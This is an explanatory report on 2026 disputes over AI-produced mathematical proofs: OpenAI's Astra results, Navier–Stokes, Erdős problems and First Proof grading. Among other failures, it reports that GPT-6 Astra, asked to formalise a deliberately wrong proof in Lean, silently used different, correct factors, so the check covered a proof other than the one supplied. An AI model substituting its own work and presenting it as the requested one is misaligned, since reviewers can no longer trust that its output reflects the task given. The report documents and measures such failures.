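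AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, found a recursive scheme with only 47 multiplications in 2022, but it requires arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The charge that the announced result was already known therefore holds only if the announcement is read literally, as a claim about multiplying one pair of complex matrices. The announced method was new as a recursive scheme, and it prompted further work. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic gave a version with 48 multiplications that avoids complex numbers.

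### The first non-sofic group

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. The release included a 249-page collection of manuscripts, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's Lean proofs of all ten results had no unproved steps. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

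The most discussed result concerned groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes (Rényi Institute, 2026). The whole numbers under addition are sofic, for example, because moves around a large enough clock face reproduce any finite part of their addition table. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and nobody knew of a group that was not sofic until Astra produced one more than 25 years later.

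The decisive step of the proof, Proposition 2.3, combines two earlier theorems. In 2016 Gábor Kun of the Rényi Institute proved that a finite network approximating a group with property (T), a rigidity condition, splits after negligible changes into expanders, which are networks that are hard to cut apart. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom of TU Dresden proved that if a good approximation is built on a single expander, any group that commutes with the property (T) group must have strong finite approximations of its own. Astra's argument adds a way to match Kun's separate expanders and extract one to which the 2019 theorem applies. It then takes Thompson's group V, an infinite group that lacks these approximations, as the commuting group. If the larger group containing both were sofic, V would have them, which is a contradiction.

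The Cambridge group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio saw an early version of OpenAI's proof on July 31 and went through it with two colleagues. He posted his own note, *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (Fournier-Facio 2026), on the evening of the announcement. In it he kept Proposition 2.3 and replaced everything else to find out which parts of the proof mattered. OpenAI's example consists of matrices over the binary Leavitt algebra, whose link to Thompson's groups other mathematicians had noticed by 2004. Fournier-Facio built a different non-sofic group without this algebra. Apart from Proposition 2.3, his argument uses fairly standard methods and only facts he knew on July 30, the day before he saw the proof.

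He concluded that Proposition 2.3 was the key novelty, but that its statement was more novel than its proof. Experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the proposition, he wrote, but might not have thought to state it. He suggested that AI models can try many such statements and see which are useful. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at about $2,000, but did not give the number of failed attempts in its announcement, so his explanation is still a conjecture.

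In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Thom (2026) similarly says that the proposition makes clever use of the 2019 theorem and that its short proof needs no new techniques. But he adds that specialists had considered other routes more promising than his and Kun's approach, including one based on quantum games. The proposition therefore combined known ingredients in a new way. Much human research also recombines known techniques, and Adamczewski and Bloom, following Tao, accept that such work can be legitimate.

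Nobody showed that the result itself was already known. In October, *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026), by Thom and H. Sandhu, credited OpenAI with the first proof that a non-sofic group exists.

The "no progress" claim, however, was wrong. Thom wrote to Bubeck and Sellke that they could not announce a decade without progress "and then use a 2019 paper in a crucial way", and called the framing intellectually dishonest. Sellke essentially agreed that it needed revision. According to Fournier-Facio, the claim was removed on August 3, two days after the announcement. Thom says colleagues had pointed out the problem from the start, so it is unclear who objected first.

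OpenAI's manuscript credited earlier work more fully than its announcement did. According to the Rényi Institute, the manuscript names Kun's theorem and the Kun–Thom theorem as its two principal inputs. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* still lists the non-sofic group as one of two results that used recent ideas without properly citing them. In the same article, Fournier-Facio says OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas and blames the company's "big PR machine". For this result, the evidence points more to a misleading announcement than to a missing citation.

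### Sphere packing and the accusation of misconduct

Scientific American's other example is a stronger case of withheld credit. Astra found new upper limits on how densely balls of equal size can fill space in high dimensions. The proof builds on a method of Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, who showed that any function meeting certain conditions yields such a limit. A better choice of function gives a lower limit.

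Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University was deeply impressed by the theorem but objected to OpenAI's account, published with the proofs, of how Astra had found it. He posted his objection on August 3, two days after the release. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, says that the account's second page presents the use of the Mellin transform on Cohn–Elkies functions as the first new idea. The transform is a standard tool for analyzing how a function behaves under stretching. Miller and Cohn had already used it for this purpose in a 2016 paper, which OpenAI did not cite.

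He told Scientific American that OpenAI was disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way", that the problem seemed "completely systematic", and that it pointed to research misconduct. His own statement supports a narrower charge. He had found one uncited source, thought that Cohn's work should have been mentioned sooner, and stopped reading soon after the second page. He inferred from similar passages that Astra's training data included the 2016 paper. That is likely, since the paper is public, but a model could also derive a standard transform independently.

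Whether the missing citation was misconduct depends partly on intent. US federal policy, which covers federally funded research, counts plagiarism as misconduct only if someone commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and excludes honest error. Miller reported that a web search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned the 2016 paper first. This makes the omission look careless, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI knew of the paper and decided to leave it out. Miller considered two explanations, that OpenAI had been careless about citations or that it could not trace ideas its model had absorbed, and said he would like to believe the second.

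OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It promised small updates to the paper that week, and Weisstein's *Soficity Conjecture* records a revision on August 6. Miller added on August 16 that he had still received no response.

The reply did not address his complaint, which was about the source of an idea, not correctness. OpenAI's announcement did not address the sources of ideas either. It discussed attribution at some length, but only to explain why humans should not claim authorship of a proof that an AI system had generated. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but did not mention responsibility for their citations. Miller and Thom both complained that the release gave no contact address, so a mathematician who recognized an idea had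 no obvious way to report it.

### Thom's question about his ChatGPT sessions

For months before the release, Thom and a colleague in Dresden had discussed extensions of the Kun–Thom work with ChatGPT, including the problem of matching expanders, which Astra's argument solves. In his August e-mail, Thom also asked whether those conversations had entered the training data or had been accessible to the model while it reasoned, a question that published papers cannot settle. According to Thom, Sellke's complete answer was "that did not happen."

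Thom let the matter rest until September, when a dispute arose over OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI then said that nobody had accessed specific user data, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the complaining mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. Thom concluded that Sellke's denial might have covered only direct access, and he called it materially misleading. He asked OpenAI to disclose the datasets, model versions and privacy settings it had based the denial on. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reported on September 10 that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts.

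There is little direct evidence that Astra used Thom's conversations. He acknowledges that the techniques were public, so their appearance in the proof does not show that his sessions influenced the model. He suspects they did because Astra took a route few specialists favored, shortly after he had discussed it at length with another OpenAI product. He doesn't identify a distinctive step that appeared in his sessions and in no public text, which would be much stronger evidence. He had switched off model training in his account on June 29, but that setting does not apply to earlier conversations, and users can't check that it works. Only OpenAI has the records that could confirm or refute his suspicion.

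Critics challenged another of the ten results, on Connes's rigidity conjecture, on the separate ground of whether the theorem matched the announced problem.

### Why these faults took specialists to find

Lean had accepted all ten proofs, but it does not check where an idea came from. Formalization can even make a borrowed idea harder to see. An author who would cite Kun's theorem in an ordinary paper may have to prove it in Lean, and the theorem can then look like any other lemma in the code.

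To trace an idea in a proof, a reader must first find the step that contains it, and the manuscripts did not always make that step easy to find. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* examines Astra's theorem about how quickly the chance of winning falls when two players must win many copies of a quantum game at once. Yuen complained that Astra's manuscript dwells on routine setup and introduces what he considered the crucial step deep in the text, without emphasis. Even after finding that step, he asked to hear from experts who found the calculations familiar.

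Miller's web search was easy because he already knew which step mattered and what it was called. An outsider would have had to pick out the Mellin transform from hundreds of technical devices in the same 249 pages, then judge whether the 2016 paper used it in the same way. In the AlphaEvolve case, a scheme with 46 multiplications was easy to find, but it took some knowledge of algebra to see why it was a different result rather than a better version of the same one.

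Miller and Thom wrote the papers that the Astra results drew on, and both were able to respond within days. Authors are good at spotting this kind of borrowing because they recognize their own ideas quickly, though they also have a personal stake in how much credit those ideas receive. If the borrowed idea comes from someone who has died or left the field, another specialist has to remember the paper and care enough to object.

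## Valid proofs of something other than the announced problem

On August 2, 2026, a day after the release of Astra's result on Connes's rigidity conjecture, J. L. Nielsen posted a paper arguing that the statement in OpenAI's Lean code did not match the conjecture. If Nielsen was right, the theorem that Lean certified was true but was not the one OpenAI had announced. Such mismatches can happen because Lean cannot check a problem in the form in which a mathematician posed it.

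### How a statement changes on the way to a proof

Someone posing a problem usually writes a sentence or two for specialists, who know which cases to exclude. Years later, someone else copies the problem into a survey or database, often in shortened form. A person or a model then turns that version into a precise statement, which in Lean means fixing a definition for every term. A condition can drop out at either stage. The AI system works only on the precise statement, but the claimant announces the proof under the original problem's name.

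A problem often becomes easier when its statement omits a condition, so a model is more likely to solve a problem misstated in this way than one stated correctly. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, five of which are easy because a condition is missing. If it proves four of those five and two of the other 95, two thirds of its proofs are of the wrong statement.

A definition can also change meaning in translation even when the wording seems to match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The translated definition therefore makes n equal to 0, and Lean accepts theorems about a number that the original text does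 not define.

### Erdős Problem 124

In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Harmonic's system Aristotle a Lean version of Problem 124, and within hours it returned a complete formal proof. The problem it solved was easier than the one posed in a 1996 paper by Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li. Vlad Tenev, a co-founder of Harmonic, announced on X that Aristotle had proved Problem 124 by itself and that the problem had been open for nearly 30 years, since that paper.

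In both versions, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of given bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. Each base d must be at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1) must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1. The 1996 version allows only powers with an exponent of at least k, for any k chosen in advance, and requires the bases to have no common factor. When Erdős restated the problem in 1997, he left out the condition on common factors, and his wording allowed the exponent 0, so each base can also add a 1 to the sum (since d⁰ = 1).

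Those 1s make the problem easy. The available terms for 3, 4 and 7 become 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Under Brown's criterion, a known result, every whole number is a sum of terms from such a list if no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1. The 7, for example, meets this condition because the earlier terms add up to 10.

The same is true of any permitted list. Let x be the next term, and for each base d let dᵐ be its smallest unused power, so dᵐ is at least x. The used powers of d add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the used powers of all the bases add up to at least x − 1. So x exceeds the sum of the earlier terms by at most 1, which completes the proof.

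Without the 1s, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and the argument fails at the first term. The numbers 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 15 are not sums of distinct terms from this list. Burr and his co-authors proved that only finitely many whole numbers are missed for 3, 4 and 7, but the general question was still open after Aristotle's proof. The common-factor condition also matters once the 1s are excluded. The bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 satisfy the condition on fractions, with a total of about 1.05. Every whole number is a sum of their powers if the 1s are allowed, but without them every sum is a multiple of 3, so two thirds of all whole numbers cannot be made.

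Commenters on Bloom's site compared the wording with the 1996 paper and found the difference within about a day. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved only one version. Bloom's page now lists the two questions separately. Tao pointed out that Erdős had posed the problem in three papers and omitted a key hypothesis in two of them.

The condition had therefore been missing from print for 28 years before anyone gave the problem to an AI system. Aristotle's code had no faults and correctly answered a question that Erdős had published, although Erdős may not have meant to allow the 1s. The announcement's mistake was to date the problem from the 1996 paper. Commenters could correct it quickly because the proof was short and the references already included the older paper.

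### Nielsen's objection to the Connes counterexample

Every group has a von Neumann algebra, an algebra of operators built from the group's multiplication table. Different groups can have the same algebra. Connes conjectured that a group with both property (T) and the ICC property never shares its algebra with a different group. A group is ICC if every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which excludes every commutative or finite group with more than one element. Disproving the conjecture requires two different groups that have both properties and the same algebra.

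A formal version that omitted ICC would be trivial to satisfy. The four two-digit binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group if they are added with a carry and any overflow is ignored, so that 01 + 01 = 10. They form a different group if they are added without carrying, because every element added to itself then gives 00. Both groups have property (T), as all finite groups do, and both have the same algebra, four copies of the complex numbers. A version that omitted property (T) instead would be nearly as easy to satisfy, because a theorem Connes published in 1976 supplies suitable pairs of groups.

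Nielsen was right to look for a mismatch in the statement, because OpenAI had used the model to formalize each argument after the manuscripts were finished, and a condition could have been lost in that translation.

No specialist seems to have upheld his objection or answered it directly, but the specialist literature contradicts it. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, describes OpenAI's construction as an infinite family of different groups that are all ICC, all have property (T) and all have the same algebra. The construction uses the carrying trick on a much larger scale. Each group in the basic pair has a commutative part and a second part, and the second part is the same in both. In one group, combining any element of the commutative part with itself gives the identity. In the other, some elements give the identity only when four copies are combined. The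 second part contains no element of finite order except the identity, so this difference is enough to show that the two groups are different.

Zhou was well placed to judge, having assembled a preliminary proof of a different counterexample by July 27 with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. MathWorld also treats the conjecture as disproved, and adds that the infinite family answers the mathematician Sorin Popa's later question of whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra.

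Zhou's description relies on OpenAI's written chapter, so it is strong evidence that the announced theorem is true but weaker evidence about the Lean code. Settling Nielsen's point completely would require reading the Lean definitions of ICC, property (T) and the algebra. On the available evidence, his report of an error was mistaken, at least as a challenge to the disproof. Including it unexamined in a list of corrections would present it as an error that one person caught within a day, when there was probably no error.

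OpenAI disproved the conjecture that Connes wrote down. According to Zhou, specialists had come to regard it as too broad and had formulated a narrower one about higher-rank lattices, the groups that first suggested Connes's conjecture. Many specialists now consider the narrower conjecture the better question, but neither counterexample addresses it because neither concerns such lattices.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI solved

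The same thing happened a month later, this time with a million-dollar prize attached to the problem as written. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal model had shown that the equations of fluid flow can break down. In the theorem, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its speed grows without bound in a finite time while its energy stays finite. Mathematicians call this "blowup". Scientific American reported the same day, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, that a second Millennium Prize Problem had been solved.

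Critics soon argued that OpenAI had solved the wrong problem, because most experts think of the Navier–Stokes problem without an outside force. The official description, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, is broader than that. It offers the prize for a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What one must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
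| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth initial flow stays smooth |
| B | Repeating periodically | None | Every smooth initial flow stays smooth |
| C | Infinite | Allowed | For some smooth initial flow and smooth force, no smooth solution exists for all time |
| D | Repeating periodically | Allowed | For some smooth initial flow and smooth force, no smooth solution exists for all time |

OpenAI proved statements C and D of the Clay Institute's Navier-Stokes problem, and it named both in its announcement and mentioned the force. The forced problem is not the one most experts had in mind. Howlett nevertheless concludes, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the result unambiguously solves the problem as the institute formulated it, though through what he calls a loophole.

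The loophole exists because the four statements are not exact opposites. A concerns fluids with no force on them, while C allows a force, so both could be true. A proof of C therefore leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without a force.

A force also gives the prover much more freedom. One can choose a velocity u and a pressure p first and then calculate the force f that would produce them:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p

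Here ν is the viscosity, and the terms on the right describe acceleration, the transport of momentum, friction and pressure. The hard part is choosing a flow whose speed becomes infinite while f stays smooth, because the enormous terms on the right must then cancel almost exactly. Without a force, they must cancel exactly at every point and time.

On September 18, ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to the unforced case. Howlett reports that the blowup disappears if the force is removed. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that the Clay problem was settled but that "the most important problem is unsolved". Two months later, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without a force. Liu reports that it came with about 600,000 lines of Lean.

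Some of the early doubts about OpenAI's claim to statement C were based on mistakes. OpenAI had said that it did not intend to claim the prize, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took this as the clearest available sign of how the company rated its result against the formal criteria. OpenAI gave a different reason, that it was releasing the result to report on the progress of its models. The article also described Alpöge and Buckmaster's result on the related Euler equations as unforced, but it was forced, and OpenAI's was the unforced one.

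### Where the Lean code and the paper differ

A second dispute about the result began on October 6, four weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had written on GitHub that its code contained formalizations "of the results presented in" its paper. Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, of King's College London and the University of Cambridge, compared the code with the paper and found that some intermediate results differ.

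One difference between the paper and the Lean version is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional torus. Here F is a given function, N is a fixed combination of derivatives, and φ is the solution. The paper bounds the size of φ and its first m derivatives using F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because its bound uses m + 5 derivatives of F.

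The extra derivative can make a large difference for a particular function. If m = 0 and F is a wave that oscillates 100 times across the torus, scaled so that its fourth derivative has a maximum of 1, its fifth derivative reaches about 628. The paper's estimate bounds φ by a constant times 1, while the Lean estimate bounds it by a constant times 628.

In this case the paper's stronger estimate is correct. Its proof splits F into waves of frequency k. Solving the equation can enlarge each wave by a factor of about |k|, but control over four extra derivatives of F makes the waves shrink like 1/|k|⁴, so the enlarged waves still shrink like 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, any power above 2 makes the total finite. The Lean proof relies on an auxiliary result that leaves 1/|k|⁴, one power more than it needs. Both its proof and its estimate are cruder than the paper's, but the estimate was enough for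 the final theorem.

The other difference is harder to assess. To establish statement C, OpenAI had to show that one flow blows up and that no other smooth flow with the same force avoids blowing up. Inequality (10.19), a step in the second part, bounds a term involving the pressure difference between two supposed solutions. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between their velocities, while the Lean bound also involves the gradient of that difference. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare. The paper proves its bound using a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof takes a different route that needs only a simpler fact, perhaps because that was easier to formalize.

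Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the final theorem to be correct, and they take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Liu says the dispute is about whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but the mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues document are in the steps leading to the theorem. The headline of Reed's (2026) news report for El-Balad.com calls the matter a proof error, but the report quotes Hansen as saying, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong."

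On October 8, Reed said it was unresolved whether OpenAI would revise the code or defend it, and Liu mentions no settlement in his or her November notes. OpenAI could address most of the complaint by changing the GitHub description to say that the code proves the main theorem, sometimes by different methods from those in the paper.

The complaint still matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its lemmas. Bastounis and colleagues give a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but Lean had checked a different proof, and the supplied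 one was still wrong. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) compares this to a roadworthiness test that certifies the wrong car.

### Reading the definitions and reading the proof

In all these cases the dispute was over something the Lean kernel does not check, so a person had to read the statement. This usually takes far less reading than a whole proof, and the amount does not depend on the proof's length. OpenAI's Lean certificate for Navier–Stokes runs to about 230,000 lines, but a reader needs only the final theorem and the definitions it uses to know what it proves.

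Checking that a proof addresses the announced problem takes a different skill from refereeing. A careful reader can find a flawed step on the page, but a statement that lacks a condition still looks sensible, so the reader has to know that the condition belongs there. For Problem 124 that meant going back to a 1996 paper, and for Connes's conjecture it means knowing what property (T) is and how Lean expresses it. A useful test is to look for an easy solution. If two groups with four elements satisfy a formal version of Connes's problem, or the proof for Problem 124 relies mostly on a list of 1s, a condition is probably missing.

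Readers cannot yet rely on software to check that a formal statement matches the original. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. It relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one of these books as formalized, but Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find one without a fatal error.

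Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always decide whether a mathematical text can be translated faithfully, because a text may define a number whose existence no program can determine. This limit applies to methods that must work on every possible text. A particular statement can still be easy to check. For example, an expert can read the three lines of Problem 124 in a few minutes.

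Checking that a Lean proof follows a written one is much slower than reading the final statement, and can take longer than refereeing the paper, because someone has to compare the two proofs step by step. Bastounis and colleagues call this work delicate and highly time-consuming. GPT-6 Astra confirmed each of the two mismatches they reported in a little over three minutes, but they had told it which passage to examine. They documented two passages in a paper of more than 120 pages and do not claim to have found every difference.

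## How often AI proofs fail when experts grade all of them

To measure how often AI proofs fail, someone has to choose a set of problems in advance and have experts grade every answer. Announcements and the objections to them can't show the failure rate, because nobody counts the sound proofs that drew no objection or the bad ones that claimants threw away. Google DeepMind did most of this grading exercise with the Erdős problems in December 2025, and a group of mathematicians called First Proof has since done it more strictly with unpublished problems.

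### From 700 open problems to four new solutions

Between December 2 and 9, 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, an agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary prose, and a component called the verifier checks it for errors. People graded only the answers that passed this check.

| Stage | Answers | Share of clearly graded answers |
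|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | |
| Clearly graded right or wrong by people | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |
| New, as far as anyone knows | 4 | 2% |

The graders marked the other 12 answers as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. More than two thirds of the clearly graded answers were fundamentally flawed, although Aletheia's verifier had passed them all. Nobody graded the answers the verifier had rejected, so the study does not show how many of those were good proofs.

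Of the 63 correct proofs, 50 solved a different problem from the one intended. Some of these mismatches arose because Bloom's site or Erdős's own papers left out conditions. More often, Aletheia chose a different meaning for a technical term because nobody had given it the site's conventions. A better prompt would have prevented some of these errors. The few mismatches that became public gave no indication that they were this common.

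Most of the team were not specialists in the relevant fields, so they first graded the answers quickly, accepting that some judgments would be unreliable. Specialists then closely examined the 27 remaining candidates. The count of 137 flawed answers therefore depends partly on quick readings by non-specialists, while the 13 successes were checked much more carefully.

Several of the 13 successes also contained mistakes. Problem 654 asks whether any n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle, must include one whose distances to the others take nearly n different values. Aletheia found a simple counterexample by putting half the points on the horizontal axis, at plus and minus powers of 2, and half on the vertical axis, at plus and minus powers of 3. From any point, the points on the other axis come in mirror-image pairs at equal distances, so no point has more than about 3n/4 different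 distances. But Aletheia gave a wrong answer to a harder version, in which no three points may lie on a line. It also added invalid arguments to its solutions of Problems 591 and 1040. Feng and colleagues left these parts out of their published solutions and explained the omissions in remarks.

The February 5, 2026, version of the study counts four of the 13 solutions as new (Problems 652, 654, 1040 and 1051) and nine as already known. Jiang and colleagues count five as new because they include Problem 935, which Feng and colleagues reclassified after first posting the paper.

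Problem 935 concerns the "powerful part" of a number, which is what remains after one removes every prime that divides it only once. Aletheia answered one of its three questions, whether the powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2) can exceed n² by as large a factor as one likes. It can, and n = 9,800 shows how:

9,800 = 2³ × 5² × 7²

9,801 = 3⁴ × 11²

9,802 = 2 × 13² × 29

Every prime factor of each of the first two numbers is repeated, and the third number is divisible by 13². The powerful part of the product is about 338 times n². A classical equation gives infinitely many pairs like the first two, and for some of them the next number is divisible by the square of a much larger prime.

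Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that he had posted the same construction on the page of a different problem on November 20, 2025. His comment was too recent to be in the model's training data, and Aletheia's logs show that it did not open the page, so Aletheia must have assembled the construction itself, from ingredients that Feng and colleagues consider a graduate student exercise.

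The count of new solutions was once nine. Every later reduction came from finding earlier solutions in the literature, not from finding mathematical errors, so the specialists' judgments of correctness held up better than their judgments of originality. According to the study, the DeepMind team corrected Barreto's Christmas post about Problem 333, and the correction appeared on the site under the name KoishiChan. Aletheia had already found the 1977 paper, by Erdős and D. J. Newman.

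Feng and colleagues worry about "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something it absorbed in training without naming the source. Their most suspicious case is Problem 1089, which a remark in a 1981 paper had already answered. Aletheia's logs contain no record of the model opening that paper, but the paper's sequel appears in them many times. Feng and colleagues still list the solution as an "independent rediscovery", because their definition only requires that the model did not take the answer directly from the earlier source. A log cannot show what a model retained from training, so the label does not rule out subconscious plagiarism.

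### First Proof's first round

The First Proof project uses questions whose answers nobody has published, which avoids most of the problem of AI solutions already being in the literature. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research on February 5, 2026. They had already proved the answers and kept them encrypted until the deadline, late on February 13. This round was an informal experiment, and the organizers did not police human help or grade the submissions.

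OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems at the midnight deadline. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had "a high chance of being correct", according to The Sociable. Scientific American soon reported that mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. By February 16 the count was down to five in the headline of Harvey (2026), *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. On February 20 OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it now believed its proof for Problem 2 was incorrect.

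The correction therefore probably came within two days, and the written withdrawal took six. It is not known who found the error, because OpenAI credited First Proof's official commentary and "further community analysis" without naming anyone. First Proof had posted that commentary on February 13 along with its own solutions, so anyone who doubted OpenAI's proof could compare it with a correct one. That comparison is impossible when a company announces a solution to a problem that nobody else has solved.

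OpenAI's five remaining proofs do not show how often a model succeeds when working alone. The company's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems.

Google DeepMind kept people out of the process until the proofs were finished. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report running two versions of Aletheia, A and B, on all ten problems. Both versions offered solutions to the same six problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10) and none to the other four. The team sent the solutions to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline. A majority of the experts the team consulted accepted at least one solution to each of the six.

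The experts accepted nine of the twelve proofs, counting every proof and not just the better one for each problem. Version B misread a term in Problem 5, and the experts considered version A's solution to Problem 8 inadequate. Version A's solution to Problem 7 contained an error about the Euler characteristic, which for a simple solid is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. Suppose a symmetry moves every point of a shape and returns everything to its place when applied twice. If the shape has finitely many pieces, the symmetry swaps them in pairs, so the Euler characteristic is even. Version A assumed it was also even for shapes that may have infinitely many pieces, where the pairing argument fails even if the Euler characteristic is still defined. First Proof had warned of this fallacy in its commentary. Version B's proof for Problem 7 was valid, and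 *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) later used both proofs to test an automated checker.

Experts disagreed only about version B's solution to Problem 8, in symplectic geometry. Three outside specialists approved it before the deadline. A mathematician at the company then expressed doubts, so the team asked for more opinions, and in the end five of seven experts accepted the proof. The other two thought it incomplete, mainly because it gave too little detail on how to smooth a surface along its edges after smoothing it at the corners. According to Feng and colleagues, none of the seven claimed to have found an error, and they differed only over whether adding the missing detail counted as a minor revision.

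If the company's own mathematician had said nothing, the published table would have shown three approvals out of three. Two of the final seven assessors, picked at random, would both have accepted the proof nearly half the time (10 in 21). Problem 10 had only two assessors, so their unanimity is weak evidence that a larger panel would have agreed.

OpenAI's five solutions and Aletheia's six together cover eight of the ten problems. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) quotes the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, who also thought the models had solved about eight but had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" as well. Nobody graded those pages, so the first round has no overall failure rate.

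### First Proof's second round

In the second round, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves and had experts grade every solution (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each of the ten new problems had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages, which an expert had checked. Four systems received the problems in one file and had 24 hours to answer without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a simple prompt. The other three, from university teams, were harnesses, which are programs that call a public model many times to draft and criticize proofs.

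The organizers gave the solutions random animal names so that referees would not know which system had written them. Thirty mathematicians graded the solutions, with three assigned to each problem and two or three reading each solution. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts, which the editors then combined. A solution passed if it was "essentially flawless" or needed only minor revisions. The editors told referees to consider a revision minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the gap without anyone checking the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof passed even if its writing or citations were bad.

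Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. One of the four systems returned nothing for Problem 6 because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions. Of these, 17 passed, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected.

| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
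| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | about $1,014 |

Technical faults also damaged some of Momus's runs, so its nine rejections probably understate its ability. A passing answer was not always complete. Problem 3 is to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds, and nobody knows the full range. The problem's contributors had proved the inequality for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and ProofCouncil passed by proving it for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of fractions.

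ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5, about the long-run behavior of a randomly disturbed equation, impressed the referees most. All three rated it essentially flawless, and it used a new method to prove a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the one in the human proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's supposedly complete proof of the same problem misquoted a theorem that holds for almost every starting state as if it held for every one. Getting from "almost every" to "every" was the hard part of the problem. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

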